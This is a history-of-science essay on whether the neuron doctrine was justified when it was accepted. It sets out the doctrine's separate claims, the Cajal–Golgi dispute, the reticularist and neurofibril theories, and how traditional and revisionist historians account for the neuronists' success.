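# Was the neuron doctrine justified when it was accepted? Historians on Cajal, Golgi and the evidence

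## What did the neuron doctrine claim, and what did its opponents claim?

The neuron doctrine is the view that the nervous system consists of separate cells, each a unit of structure, development, nutrition and function. The German anatomist Wilhelm Waldeyer introduced the word "neuron" in an 1891 review to mean a nerve cell and everything that grows out of it. The doctrine's older rival was the reticular theory, a family of views in which nerve cells join into one continuous network. Historians call supporters of the two views neuronists and reticularists.

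The most prominent neuronist was Santiago Ramón y Cajal, a Spanish scientist who studied tissues under the microscope. The most prominent reticularist was Camillo Golgi of the University of Pavia, who invented the stain both men relied on. They shared the 1906 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine and lectured on consecutive days, Golgi against the doctrine and Cajal for it. Each man spelled out what he took the doctrine to be, so the two lectures are a good guide to the dispute.

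### The nerve cell and the black reaction

A nerve cell has a cell body, which contains the nucleus, and two kinds of outgrowth. The dendrites, of which there are usually several, branch like trees near the cell body. The single, thin axon may run a long way, in some cases from the spinal cord to a muscle in the foot, before it splits into terminal branches, and it can give off side branches, called collaterals, along its course. The terms "dendrite" and "axon" are newer than the dispute. Wilhelm His proposed the first in 1889 and Albert von Kölliker the second in 1896, according to Bentivoglio, Cotrufo and colleagues (2019), in *The Original Histological Slides of Camillo Golgi and His Discoveries*. Before that, anatomists wrote of "protoplasmic processes" and the "axis cylinder" or "nerve process", and Golgi and Cajal often still did in 1906.

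Anatomists knew well before 1873 that nervous tissue contains cells. Otto Deiters, whose book came out in 1865, teased single cells out of the ox spinal cord with a needle and drew them with an axon and branching dendrites, but he could not see where these went. The usual stains, carmine and haematoxylin, were little help. *De la théorie cellulaire à la théorie neuronale* (Tixier-Vidal, 2010) explains that these stains coloured every cell in the slice, so anatomists had to cut slices only two or three thousandths of a millimetre thick to make anything out, and a branch passes out of such a thin slice almost at once. *The dendritic spine story* (DeFelipe, 2015) reports that only the cell body and the nearest stretches of the dendrites and axon remained visible.

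Golgi's black reaction of 1873 removed much of this difficulty. He hardened blocks of tissue in potassium dichromate for a day to seven weeks or more, then moved them to silver nitrate. Silver chromate forms and fills a few cells, including their fine branches, while the rest of the tissue stays a clear yellow. The cells are apparently filled at random, and nobody has yet explained why these cells fill and others don't. Because so few cells turn black, the slices can be thick, and the observer can follow a branch down through them by turning the focus. Bentivoglio and colleagues measured two of the surviving sections from Golgi's laboratory at 0.15 to 0.2 millimetres thick.

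With this method, Golgi saw whole dendritic trees for the first time and found that dendrites end freely. He also found that every nerve cell has one axon, which he believed always starts from the cell body, and that the axon gives off collaterals. Earlier anatomists had thought axons were unbranched. Cajal first saw such preparations in 1887, so he and Golgi were looking at the same kind of slide when they disagreed. In 1888, Cajal argued that the branches of axons end freely too.

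### The claims, one by one

Waldeyer's definition, as Golgi (1906) translated it in *The neuron doctrine*, says that the nervous system consists of innumerable units "anatomically and genetically independent of each other", where "genetically" refers to their origin in the embryo. Each unit has a body, a fibre and terminal branches, with no separate mention of dendrites. Other anatomists then made the idea more precise and extended it, and Golgi's list of what it had come to include covers embryology, adult anatomy, physiology, contact and nutrition. Golgi opposed the doctrine, but later writers give nearly the same list. The neuroanatomist Ray Guillery (2004), in *Observations of synaptic structures*, describes nerve cells under the doctrine as developmental, functional, structural and trophic (nutritive) units that contact each other at specialized junctions.

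Numbered, with a sixth claim that came to travel with the others, the doctrine looks like this:

1. The nerve cell is one anatomical unit. Its body, its dendrites and its axon with all the branches are parts of a single cell, in the adult as well as in the embryo.
2. Nerve cells meet by contact and do not fuse. Their relation is contiguity (they touch or nearly touch) and not continuity (one shared substance without a boundary). Anatomists call the fusion of two branches an anastomosis, and on this claim there are none between nerve cells.
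3. Each nerve cell develops from one embryonic cell.
4. The nerve cell is a unit of nutrition. The outgrowths depend on their own cell body, and a fibre that loses its connection with the body dies.
5. The nerve cell is a unit of function. Nervous activity is the activity of individual cells, which pass signals to one another.
6. Signals enter a nerve cell by its dendrites and body and leave by its axon. This is the law of dynamic polarization.

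Someone can accept one of these claims without accepting the rest. Cells might develop separately and fuse afterwards, a possibility Golgi raised, which would make claim 3 true and claim 2 false. Or they might stay separate but work only in large groups, which would make claim 2 true and claim 5 false. Evidence can also bear on one claim and not the others. Guillery points out in *Early electron microscopic observations of synaptic structures in the cerebral cortex* that the electron microscope provided evidence about only one part of the doctrine, the discontinuity between cells (claim 2).

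Neuronists also held some of the claims in more specific forms than those listed. Besides denying fusion, Ramón y Cajal (1906) argued in *The structure and connexions of neurons* that the endings of an axon always make contact with the body or dendrites of another cell, and never with other axon endings alone. He thought that a cement or special conducting substance might hold the surfaces together, and that current passed by "a sort of induction or influence from a distance". In a textbook that DeFelipe quotes, he instead compared the junction to a splice between two wires. The two descriptions differ on whether anything separates the cells, but both are compatible with claim 2, since contiguity includes both touching and nearly touching.

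Claim 5 appeared early and with little argument. In his 1888 paper on the brains of birds, Cajal reported that he had not been able to see an anastomosis between the branches of different axons in his preparations, and in the same passage he called each nerve cell an absolutely autonomous physiological canton. Calling the cells autonomous is a claim about how the brain works, and their separateness alone does not establish it.

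Dynamic polarization became part of the doctrine later than the other claims. Cajal and the Belgian anatomist Arthur van Gehuchten inferred it from the arrangement of cells in places where the direction of signals is obvious. In the retina, for instance, signals must start at the light-sensitive cells and finish in the brain, and the dendrites of each later cell in the chain face the incoming signal while the axon points onward. *Cajal's contributions to vestibular research* dates the principle to 1889, a year after Cajal's first paper on free endings and two years before Waldeyer's review. Yet Waldeyer's definition leaves it out and conflicts with it, because he allowed sensory impulses to travel in either direction. Even Golgi, who disputed the principle, told his audience not to count it as an essential part of the neuron theory, because it was one possible interpretation of nerve function.

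Cajal himself altered the law to accommodate the sensory cells in the ganglia beside the spinal cord. Each of these cells has a single process that splits like a T, with one arm running out to the skin and the other into the cord. Signals arrive along the outer arm, which looks like an axon. To save the law, Cajal counted that arm as a dendrite, and he later accepted that the signal crosses from one arm to the other without passing through the cell body. His 1906 formula therefore has dendrites conducting towards the cell "or axon". These changes did not affect claims 1 to 5. Some modern definitions of the doctrine still include the law, and Guillery's, for example, includes polarity.

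### More than the cell theory

The neuron doctrine can be seen as a late extension of the cell theory to nervous tissue, the last tissue that had seemed not to fit it. In Tixier-Vidal's summary, the cell theory has two principles: the cell is the fundamental unit of living things, which Theodor Schwann established for animals in 1839, and every cell comes from an existing cell, which Rudolf Virchow expressed as a formula in 1855. She quotes the historian of science Marc Klein, who called the neuron theory no more than an orthodox sub-chapter of the cell theory. *Kuhnian revolutions in neuroscience* also presents the dispute as being about whether the cell theory applied to the nervous system.

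Guillery (2007), in *Relating the neuron doctrine to the cell theory*, rejects that reading because the doctrine claims more than the cell theory does. The individual claims support him. The cell theory allows cells to join once they exist. Skeletal muscle fibres form when many cells fuse, and no biologist thinks they refute the theory. Golgi gave an example from the skin, where anatomists had thought the cells of the deep layer were independent until better methods showed bundles of fibrils running from one to the next. Nobody concluded that they were not cells. Claim 2 is therefore an addition to the cell theory. So is claim 3, because a nerve fibre built by a whole row of cells would still have come from cells. Claim 5 goes further still, since heart muscle cells beat together and are still cells, and claim 6 has no counterpart in the cell theory. Claim 1 comes closest, but the cell theory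 does not settle whether the tip of a fibre a metre away from a nucleus belongs to that nucleus's cell.

A reticularist could therefore accept the cell theory, and Golgi did. He classified nerve cells, drew them and argued about their function. He objected to the idea that they were independent, which Waldeyer's word "neuron" was meant to express. He opened his Nobel lecture by complaining that many authors had begun to use "neuron" as a mere synonym for "nerve cell". This looser use made his objection hard to state.

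### Gerlach's network

Bock (2013), in *Cajal, Golgi, Nansen, Schäfer and the Neuron Doctrine*, describes the reticular theory as the view that nerve cells fuse into a diffuse network. This description fits the theory's founder, the German anatomist Joseph von Gerlach, better than it fits Golgi.

Gerlach proposed his theory in 1871 and 1872, before the black reaction, from tissue he had stained with carmine and gold chloride. He held that the finest branches of the dendrites fuse into a net. He thought some nerve fibres were the axons of particular cells and others arose from the net. Anatomists had speculated about a connecting network before Gerlach because sensory fibres enter the spinal cord at the back and motor fibres leave it at the front, so a signal has to get across. Kölliker admitted several times that no section let him make out in detail how the fibres were related, but he still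 postulated a continuous network as a hypothesis. Tixier-Vidal calls the reticular theory of this period essentially speculative. That seems fair, since Gerlach placed his fusions in the finest branches, which the stains of the time showed worst.

### Golgi's diffuse nervous network

Golgi repeatedly said that Gerlach was wrong, because he had followed dendrites to their ends and found no net there. Many of them ran to the surface of the brain or attached themselves to blood vessels, so he concluded that they helped feed the cell. He never ruled out that they also played some part in nervous activity. Bentivoglio and colleagues found arrows in his 1883 drawings that run from the dendrites through the cell to the axon, the direction later described by the law of dynamic polarization.

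The network that Golgi himself proposed was made of axons. In cells of his first type, the axon gives off collaterals but remains distinct and usually continues as a nerve fibre. In cells of his second type, the axon divides repeatedly until it can no longer be distinguished. He held that the collaterals of the first type and the whole branching axons of the second enter a diffuse nervous network, along with side branches and dividing ends of fibres from elsewhere, including the sensory fibres of the spinal cord. He believed that this network ran through all the grey matter (the tissue where the cell bodies lie) and insisted that it was an anatomical structure he had observed, not a hypothesis.

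DeFelipe writes that Golgi thought the axon branches in this network fused, but Golgi's lecture is less clear. He reported some true connections between fibres in the spinal cord, which formed a closed lattice. But he added that transmission did not depend on them, because the fibres had no insulating sheath and ran so close together that contacts were "more than sufficient for an impulse to be transmitted in any direction". A few sentences later he nevertheless concluded that the network proved the anatomical and functional continuity of nerve cells. Continuity in that sense is compatible with much of claim 2. He denied claim 5 without qualification, however, holding that nerve cells act together in groups and not as individuals.

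The anatomical dispute between the two laureates was therefore narrower than their tone suggests. Ramón y Cajal credited Golgi with showing that dendrites end freely, but they disagreed about the last stretch of the axon. In the cerebellum, for example, small cells of the outer layer send their axons down towards the large Purkinje cells. Cajal described the axons' branches as ending in a basket around the Purkinje cell's body. Golgi had checked the same fibres and maintained that they only pass close by and continue into the network in the layer beneath.

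### Fibrils that cross from cell to cell

Towards the end of the century, new stains revealed neurofibrils, fine threads inside nerve cells, which gave rise to a different kind of reticular theory. In worms, the Hungarian zoologist István Apáthy described neurofibrils that passed from one cell into another. Albrecht Bethe, a German physiologist, treated the fibrils as independent conducting paths that could run from one dendrite to the next without connecting with the interior of the cell. If the fibrils do the conducting, the cell's boundary matters little for function, and Bethe wrote that the cell's role as the centre of nervous activity was speculation without convincing proof. Hans Held and others later reported fibrils that joined the swollen tips of axon branches to the cells those tips rested on.

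Cajal accepted that the fibrils existed and stained them himself, but in his preparations they formed a net within each nerve cell and did not leave it. Golgi granted that Apáthy's worm results, if taken at face value, would destroy the neuron theory, but he saw no justification for extending them to vertebrates. The English physiologist Charles Sherrington, who introduced the word "synapse" for the junction between nerve cells, made the same distinction. In the passage that DeFelipe reproduces, he accepted observations that many invertebrate nerve cells are continuous, but held that a surface of separation probably exists between those of vertebrates. Claim 2 thus has a narrow version, for vertebrates, and a wide one, for animals in general. Cajal leaned towards the wide version and cited work on invertebrates to support it.

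Claim 3 had its own opponents. Bethe and several others revived the chain theory, which held that a nerve fibre outside the brain and spinal cord forms when a row of embryonic cells fuses end to end. Its supporters also pointed to cut nerves whose far portion seemed to regenerate without help from the cell body, which would count against claim 4. The theory concerned how fibres arise and did not require a network. Golgi declined to use it because work in his own laboratory had shown new fibres growing out of old ones, but he did not think this proved claim 3 either.

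The table compares the three networks with the numbered claims. Gerlach wrote about twenty years before Waldeyer, so his column shows what his theory implies about each claim.

| Claim | Gerlach | Golgi | Neurofibril theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One anatomical unit | Denied: dendrites merge in the net, and some fibres start from it | Denied for the ends of axons, which lose their identity in the network | Denied: the fibrils run through more than one cell |
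| 2. Contact without fusion | Denied: dendrites fuse | Doubtful: some fusion, but contact would be enough | Denied: fibrils cross the boundary |
| 3. One embryonic cell | Left open | Unproved | Left open by the fibrils; Bethe denied it on other grounds |
| 4. Unit of nutrition | Left open | Evidence from degenerating fibres proves nothing about single cells | Left open by the fibrils; Bethe's work on regeneration told against it |
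| 5. Unit of function | Denied | Denied: cells act in groups | Denied: fibrils conduct, whatever cell they lie in |
| 6. Dynamic polarization | Left open | Denied as a general law | Hard to square with fibrils that run from dendrite to dendrite |

Claim 5 was the only one that all three theories flatly contradicted, and an observation that refuted one theory could leave another intact. Golgi's finding that dendrites end freely refuted Gerlach's net. Evidence that fibrils stopped at the edge of the cell would have refuted Apáthy and Bethe, but it would not have shown where the last branches of an axon go, which is what Golgi's network depended on.

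## When was the neuron doctrine accepted, by whom, and how firmly?

Whether anatomists accepted the neuron doctrine too early depends on when they accepted it, and they accepted the six claims at different times. The doctrine spread fast in the early 1890s, lost support to theories based on neurofibrils from about 1898, and recovered after 1903.

### Denials of the network before Cajal

Others rejected the network before Cajal. Bock gives priority to Edward Schäfer in London, who wrote in 1877 that each nerve fibre in the jellyfish he had examined was distinct from every other. Three more men independently reached similar views in 1886 and 1887. Wilhelm His, a professor of anatomy at Leipzig who studied human embryos, suggested in October 1886 giving up the idea that a nerve fibre must be continuous with whatever it acts on. August Forel, a psychiatrist in Zurich who traced the damage that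 follows when nerve fibres are cut, wrote in January 1887 that there is no network and that each cell only touches its neighbour. Fridtjof Nansen, a zoologist in Bergen, had gone to Pavia in 1886 to learn the black reaction. In his 1887 monograph, he reported that he had examined a great many preparations without finding one undoubted anastomosis, and he concluded that as a rule there are none.

These denials changed few minds. In an article of July 1907, which Partsalis, Blazquez and Triarhou (2013) translated into English in *The renaissance of the neuron doctrine*, Cajal wrote that His and Forel had offered no proof and persuaded nobody, because they could not show where nerve fibres end in the grey matter. That account suited Cajal, since it left the proof to him, but Nansen's case suggests that he was at least partly right. Nansen had the right stain and had looked for fusions in simple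 sea creatures without finding any, but Bock says that his work was then largely forgotten, perhaps because people doubted that findings in animals applied to humans. Nansen's finding was also negative, whereas by 1889 Cajal could describe where the last branches of an axon go in birds and mammals. Some form nests around cell bodies and others climb along dendrites.

### Berlin, October 1889

Cajal recalled in his autobiography that, at first, the publications he read either ignored his papers of 1888 and 1889 or mentioned him with contempt. Few anatomists could have checked his results, because few used the black reaction. DeFelipe quotes Cajal's explanation that students in France and Germany kept to their master's methods, while the great investigators thought it beneath them to borrow a method from someone else.

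Cajal therefore took his work to the meeting of the German Anatomical Society at the University of Berlin in October 1889. By his account, the prejudice against him vanished once people had seen his demonstration, and Kölliker was the most interested of them. Kölliker, then 72, was the senior figure in German histology and edited a leading zoological journal. He had earlier postulated a continuous network himself, but he changed his mind and was impressed enough to learn Spanish. Cajal credited Kölliker's authority for how quickly his ideas then spread.

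Most of this comes from Cajal's autobiography, which may not be exact. Bock reports that the Cajal collections hold a slide of cerebral cortex, prepared by Golgi's method, that Cajal dated 1886 in his own hand. The autobiography says he first saw the method a year later. Nobody doubts that the Berlin meeting took place, but it is less clear what Kölliker accepted there. Cajal was showing preparations, and no one had yet formulated a "neuron doctrine" for Kölliker to accept. The safest reading is that he accepted what the slides showed, which was that axon branches end freely around other cells. That is the disputed part of claim 1 (the nerve cell is one anatomical unit), and it makes claim 2 (contact without fusion) credible.

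In his Nobel lecture, Ramón y Cajal credited Kölliker with confirming particular findings himself, rather than relying only on what he had seen in Berlin. These included that a sensory fibre entering the spinal cord splits like a Y, with one branch running up the cord and the other down, and that collaterals of these fibres run to the motor cells. Other anatomists, including van Gehuchten and the Swede Gustaf Retzius, confirmed similar details. These repetitions made it very unlikely that Cajal had been careless or had seen what he wanted to see. They were weaker evidence against a fault in Golgi's stain, the black reaction, because anatomists who used the same stain would have repeated the fault. Cajal could also point to agreement from a quite different stain, methylene blue, which Paul Ehrlich had introduced for nerves in 1886.

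### What Waldeyer added in 1891

Waldeyer, professor of anatomy in Berlin, published his review in a German medical weekly between 29 October and 10 December 1891. Bock counts six articles, but Partsalis and colleagues list page ranges for only five.

Waldeyer added no observations of his own. Cajal complained in 1907 that Spaniards kept crediting Waldeyer with research on the question, when he had only summarized the work of Cajal, His, Kölliker and others, reproduced their most compelling figures and supplied a name. Cajal was hardly neutral, but *Wilhelm Waldeyer* (Scheuerlein, Pape-Köhler and Köckerling, 2021), a biographical article with no stake in the quarrel, also credits Waldeyer less for original research than for summarizing and naming new concepts. (He coined "chromosome" as well.) The article gets the order of events wrong, however, when it describes Waldeyer postulating that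 the nerve cell is the basic unit and Cajal establishing it afterwards. Cajal's first papers came two and three years before Waldeyer's review, and DeFelipe describes that early work as the review's main core.

Waldeyer's support for free endings rested on Cajal's preparations, so it was not independent evidence. The evidence for the doctrine was therefore no stronger in December 1891 than in October.

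Waldeyer's contribution was to join claims that had come from different people. Cajal later credited His with the idea that the nerve cell is a unit of development, and said that his own work had led to the ideas that it is an anatomical and a physiological unit. Because a single word now covered all these claims, an anatomist whom Cajal's drawings had convinced about the ends of axons could easily accept claim 3 (each nerve cell develops from one embryonic cell) and claim 5 (the nerve cell is a unit of function) at the same time. This probably helped the doctrine spread, and it also made it harder to see which claims people had examined for themselves.

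It is uncertain how far Waldeyer's review caused the doctrine's acceptance and how far it recorded it. DeFelipe writes that the doctrine became popular with the review. Cajal wrote in 1907 that his findings of 1888 and 1889 spread rapidly through the schools, many anatomists confirmed them, the neuron concept rose to the rank of "scientific dogma", and finally Waldeyer popularized it. This can't be an exact chronology, because Cajal lists the embryologist Ross Harrison among those who confirmed and used his findings, but in the same article counts Harrison's work among the advances of the previous three years. Two years is also a short time for a dogma to form. More likely, a small group of microscopists who had used the black reaction came to agree between 1889 and 1891, and the larger number who had not used it followed after the review.

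### How far the doctrine had spread by 1900

Arnstein (1900), in *The doctrine of neurons before the court of the newest researchers*, published in the Russian journal *Neurology Bulletin*, wrote that the doctrine had entered neurologists' thinking very quickly because its basic propositions were clear and definite and explained the paths by which excitation travels through the nervous system.

A theory's clarity can help it spread but doesn't show that it is true, and Arnstein did also list evidence. He wrote that the doctrine rested mainly on Golgi's method and agreed with the results of several older methods, with the embryology of His, and with experimental physiology, pathology and clinical medicine. However, he said the older methods agreed as far as the course of nerve bundles was concerned. Golgi and Cajal disagreed about the last branches of single axons, not about bundles, and Arnstein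 relied on Golgi's method for the relation of a fibre to a cell. So the long list of agreeing methods supported claim 2 less than it might seem to.

By then most of the field had accepted the doctrine. DeFelipe calls it the most accepted theory of nervous organization by the end of the century. He says it treated the neuron as the anatomical, physiological, genetic and metabolic unit of the nervous system, which covers claims 1, 3, 4 and 5. Cajal remembered 1898 as a time when "neuronism was in full vogue". But Arnstein's title presented the doctrine as on trial, and by 1900 it did have serious critics.

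### The reticularist revival

Apáthy began the revival with a long paper on the neurofibrils, which he called the conducting element of the nervous system. Bethe (1903) recalled in the preface to his textbook *Allgemeine Anatomie und Physiologie des Nervensystems* that the paper had stirred up a lively movement among neurologists almost five years earlier. Bethe had confirmed Apáthy's results in the leech, and in 1898 he extended the study of fibrils to humans, dogs, rabbits and frogs. He did not publish the recipe for his stain until 1900, so for two years other anatomists could hardly repeat the work. Held and the German neuropathologist Franz Nissl also opposed the doctrine.

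In his 1907 article Cajal sorted the opponents' arguments into three groups, which bear on different claims. The structural argument, which contradicted claims 1 and 5, was that neurofibrils were the true conducting units. Cajal replied that Bethe's stain coloured only the thicker fibrils. Better stains also coloured the finer ones, which joined the thicker ones into a single mesh inside each cell, so the separate fibrils Bethe had described were an artefact of incomplete staining. Cajal also argued from the nerve endings in muscle, where the fibrils form closed loops. If impulses travelled only along fibrils, an impulse arriving there would turn back without making the muscle contract. Finally, the fibrils were too unstable to be fixed conducting paths. In his Nobel lecture, Cajal showed the spinal cord of a young rabbit in which six hours at 10 °C had altered the fibrils.

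The argument about connections was against claim 2. Bethe held that a fine net on the surface of the nerve cell joined the axon endings outside it to the fibrils inside. He let Cajal examine his original slides, so this is one of the better-tested points in the dispute. Cajal concluded that the axon endings had not taken the stain and that Bethe had mistaken the surface net for them. He also found that the net and the inner fibrils overlapped in the line of sight but did not join. Held and others then abandoned the idea of the net and looked for the connection in the swollen tips of the axon branches. Cajal dismissed this too, saying they had misread preparations made with his own stain.

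The third group, the arguments about development, damaged the doctrine most. They came from the chain theory, which held that rows of fused cells build the nerve fibres, contrary to claim 3. According to Cajal, panic spread among the doctrine's defenders, and until 1903 most publications on regeneration and the embryonic growth of nerves followed the chain theory. Van Gehuchten, a close ally, still held that the adult nerve cell is an anatomical unit (claim 1) but conceded that many embryonic cells might have built its axon, so he doubted claim 3.

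Cajal's new reduced silver stain, which coloured young axons as they grew, shifted the argument in his favour within a few years. In 1907 he reported that several supporters of the chain theory had joined his side, that one of its founders, Anton Dohrn, had retracted after studying stingray embryos, and that even Bethe had made concessions. Cajal was a party to the dispute and was writing to reassure his readers, but his report is more credible because he named people who could have contradicted him and admitted how badly the argument had been going for him before.

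Kölliker changed his mind about the neuron doctrine at 72, while some of its opponents were young. Bethe, born in 1872, was still in his twenties when he took up Apáthy's cause, and Cajal complained about a "noisy flock" of young anti-neuronists. For them the doctrine was the established view, and attacking it was a way to make a name. These events fit poorly with the physicist Max Planck's remark that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it, which Bock quotes and applies to the long survival of the reticular theory.

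Cajal's article was a reply to Eduardo García Solá, a pathologist and the Rector of the University of Granada, who had written of the "decadence of the neuron". Three Spanish journals and one in Argentina printed it. By calling the doctrine's recent fortunes a renaissance, Cajal conceded that there had been a decline, though its extent is hard to judge. Golgi said in his Nobel lecture that the doctrine was going out of favour, but admitted that most anatomists, physiologists and pathologists still supported it. It seems that the doctrine kept majority support through these years but was no longer considered settled.

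The dispute did not end in 1907 either. Cajal predicted that Held's version of the reticular theory would replace Bethe's and that the dispute would shift rather than end. In 1933, a year before his death, he was still defending the doctrine in *¿Neuronismo o Reticularismo?*. At 81, he would have had little reason to write the book if every opponent had already given up. Bock quotes a verdict that the book settled the issue, but he himself dates the final proof to the electron microscopy of the 1950s.

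### How sure the supporters were

Cajal expressed both great confidence and real doubt, sometimes within a page. He told his Nobel audience that in twenty-five years he had never met a single fact against his propositions, and that his view of the form of the nerve cell could be considered definitive. He then said that no one could reject in advance the possibility that some undiscovered system of filaments ties the neurons together, as creepers tie the trees of a tropical forest, and that his assertions could go no further than the methods of the day. Almost at once he added that he saw no reason for scepticism.

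Cajal's confidence and his doubt are compatible if they concern different things. He was certain about the course, shape and endings of the branches as he had seen them in his preparations. He allowed that finer links might exist that his stains did not show. But if such links were continuous with the cells they joined, claim 2 would be false, so his reservation applied to the doctrine's central claim.

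He returned to the point in 1907. If someone found the connecting threads, he wrote, his own work would be "completed and perfected", since the branches and contacts he had described would still be there, and he would have to erase a couple of paragraphs from his books and monographs. He could be relaxed about this because he regarded the neuron concept as a German idea for which he had only supplied facts. Yet in the same article he insisted that the concept was not a theory but a plain statement of observed facts. These two positions contradict each other, because if the doctrine could be false while all his facts remained true, it went beyond those facts.

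Cajal also said he would join the reticularists for one clear and constant fact in their favour, even one no larger than a grain of mustard. This was a harder test than it sounds, because the fact had to be constant. In the Nobel lecture he had said that any fusions between nerve cells, if they existed, would be accidents or deformities, of almost no value beside the nearly infinite number of free endings, so an opponent who found a few would not have met his condition. That is fair enough for claim 2 as a general rule, which a handful of exceptions would not refute, but a single well-documented case ought to count against the stronger claim that nerve cells never fuse.

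Sherrington was more careful in his 1906 book, long passages of which Thomson (2021) reproduces in *Circuits and Synapses*. He treated the existence of a surface between one neuron and the next as a structural question, on which the study of tissues might give valuable information. If there was such a surface, he argued, much that was peculiar to conduction in reflexes would be easier to explain. He noted that microscopic work on vertebrates on the whole favoured a surface, and that degeneration after injury stopped at the boundary of the neuron. From this evidence he concluded only that a surface was "likely" in vertebrates.

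Bock writes that Sherrington proposed the word "synapse" in 1897 for a gap between nerve cells, for which the evidence was already strong. In the 1906 passages, however, Sherrington wrote of a surface or membrane, and he justified the term as convenient given the junction's probable importance. Using the word did not imply that he had seen the junction. In the same book he remarked that nowhere in physiology was the cell theory more often part of the framework of the argument than in the study of nervous reactions. A leading physiologist could therefore organize his whole subject around separate nerve cells while considering their separateness probable.

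### The candidate dates

The table shows who had accepted which claims at each date. The entry for Berlin depends on Cajal's recollection, and those for 1898–1900 and 1903 describe general opinion, which nobody surveyed.

| Date | Who | Claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1886–87 | His, Forel and Nansen, separately | His: 3, and doubt about the need for continuity. Forel and Nansen: 2 |
| 1888–89 | Cajal | 1, 2 and 5, then 6 (signals enter by the dendrites and leave by the axon) |
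| October 1889 | Kölliker and some others in Berlin | 1 for the ends of axons, and probably 2 |
| December 1891 | Waldeyer and most of those whose work he summarized | 1, 3 and 5, with 2 implied by "anatomically independent" |
| 1898–1900 | Most neurologists and anatomists | 1 to 5, with 6 as an optional addition |
| About 1903 | A divided field | Van Gehuchten kept 1 and gave up 3. The chain theory also put 4 in doubt |
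| 1906–07 | Cajal, with "many neurologists and physiologists"; Sherrington | Cajal: all six. Sherrington: 2 as likely, for vertebrates |
| 1933 | Cajal, against remaining opponents | 1 to 5, with additions on disease and electrical activity |

General acceptance of claims 1 and 2 is most fairly dated between Waldeyer's review and 1898. Whether that acceptance was justified depends on what the black reaction, methylene blue, embryos and cut nerves could show in the 1890s, not on the reduced silver preparations, which came later. Claim 3 needs a later date, because many who had accepted it with the rest of the doctrine were ready to drop it around 1900. It became secure, if it did at all, only with the work on growing nerves after 1903.

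## What do the traditional and the revisionist histories say?

Historians mostly agree about what happened between 1886 and 1906 but disagree about why the neuronists won. In the traditional history, Cajal saw what other anatomists had missed, his evidence won them over, and the electron microscope later proved him right. Revisionist historians dispute different parts of this account, though several accept its central claim that Cajal was right about the network.

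### The traditional history at its strongest

Weak versions of the traditional history are easy to find. Cérebro & Mente's *Neurons and Synapses*, a popular account, has Golgi "stubbornly defend" his theory in 1906 in the face of all the evidence. The biographical article *Wilhelm von Waldeyer* describes the truth as "totally different" from what Golgi proposed, which overlooks everything he and Cajal agreed on. *Cajal's contributions to vestibular research* says that Cajal refuted the reticular theory by showing that impulses pass "through contact rather than contiguity". The last word should presumably be "continuity", since contact is a form of contiguity, and the error obscures the distinction that the dispute was about.

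De Carlos and Borrell (2007), two researchers at the Instituto Cajal in Madrid, give a much better version in *A historical reflection of the contributions of Cajal and Golgi*. They trace Cajal's success to his changes to Golgi's method. He adjusted the time in the hardening bath to the region, the species and the age of the animal, and he repeated the procedure on the same tissue. When he realized that most fibres with a fatty sheath did not take the stain, he turned to young animals and embryos, whose fibres have not yet grown this sheath. There, the last branches of the axon stood out clearly.

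So although Golgi and Cajal used the same stain, Cajal had better preparations of the part they disagreed about. This is a good but not decisive reason to prefer his reading, because free endings in an embryo do not rule out Golgi's suggestion that nerve cells fuse later.

DeFelipe (2025), who also works at the Instituto Cajal, argues in *Cajal and the discovery of the Golgi method* that anatomists of the period had similar microscopes and methods, and that Cajal differed from the rest in his pursuit of detail. His main example is the dendritic spine, a tiny projection from the surface of a dendrite. Golgi and others took the spines for artefacts. Cajal at first suspected the same, since silver can settle in lumps, but he changed his mind because the spines appeared constantly, even where the rest of the staining was delicate. He later found them with methylene blue as well. DeFelipe contrasts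 this with Aleksander Dogiel, who in 1893 drew two cells of the human retina joined by a thick dendrite. Dogiel used a camera lucida, a device that lays the microscope's image over the drawing paper, but DeFelipe still considers the connection a mistake.

The last part of the case is that Cajal was right about the spines, the gap between neurons and the growth cone, so he was probably not just lucky. The electron microscope showed that a space of about 10 to 20 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) separates the two sides of a synapse. De Carlos and Borrell also cite the growth cone, the swollen tip of a growing axon, which Cajal described in chick embryos in 1890. He inferred from dead tissue that the tip crept forward and that chemicals from nearby cells attracted or repelled it, and later research confirmed this.

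Cajal's success with spines and growth cones makes him a more trustworthy observer, but it doesn't tell us what he could see at the junction between neurons. Spines and growth cones are large enough to see with a light microscope, while a gap of 20 nanometres is much harder to see. De Carlos and Borrell also praise him for picturing processes that nobody could see in fixed tissue. He had a gift for this, but some of his correct conclusions therefore went well beyond what his preparations showed, and the same may be true of his conclusion that neurons do not fuse.

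The traditional history is still told. García-Lorenzo, Herreras and DeFelipe (2025), in *Cajal's legacy in the digital era*, call Cajal's finding that axons end freely "decisive" and credit his ideas with helping to inspire artificial neural networks. They find it ironic that Golgi became the main advocate of the reticular theory despite the clarity of his own method. This is ironic only if the clear images settled the question. If they did not show how the finest axon branches end, Golgi had no reason to think they contradicted his theory.

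### How the account was made

The main source is Cajal's autobiography, *Recuerdos de mi vida*, whose volume on his scientific work came out in 1917. De Carlos and Borrell take four "laws" from it and treat them as the starting point of the doctrine. Two are anatomical and cover the free endings of axons and their contacts with other cells. Cajal presented the other two, about the path of the impulse and how it crosses between cells, as conclusions from the anatomy.

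In this form the doctrine follows neatly from observation. But Cajal was writing almost thirty years after the event, and he simplified his opponents' views. He attributed the same diffuse network to "Gerlach, Golgi and most other neurologists", although Golgi had rejected Gerlach's net of dendrites. He also said that Golgi gave dendrites a merely nutritive role, although Golgi had left open the possibility that they took some part in nervous activity.

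The autobiography is also the source for the scene in Berlin in 1889, where Cajal, then unknown, won over Kölliker. Van Gehuchten described the same scene in a speech, quoted by DeFelipe, at a celebration of his twenty-five years of teaching at Leuven. He remembered Cajal standing alone among "smiles of incredulity", then leading Kölliker to a corner of the demonstration hall to look at the slides. He said that Kölliker had confirmed everything a few months later. Van Gehuchten was a close ally of Cajal and was speaking long afterwards, but he had been in the room, and his account supports Cajal's on the main points.

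Cajal's explanation for the earlier neglect, the pride and loyalties of other anatomists, is more doubtful. Jones (2010), in *Cajal's debt to Golgi*, attributes it instead to the difficulty of the black reaction, which few people could get to work. Kölliker visited Pavia in 1888, after corresponding with Golgi, and still failed to make it work. If Jones is right, Cajal showed Kölliker in Berlin what Kölliker had been trying to produce, and the encounter had less to do with overcoming prejudice. Cajal's own history fits this reading. He knew of the method before he saw good slides, but thought it not worth using because the French textbook he relied on gave it only a few indifferent lines.

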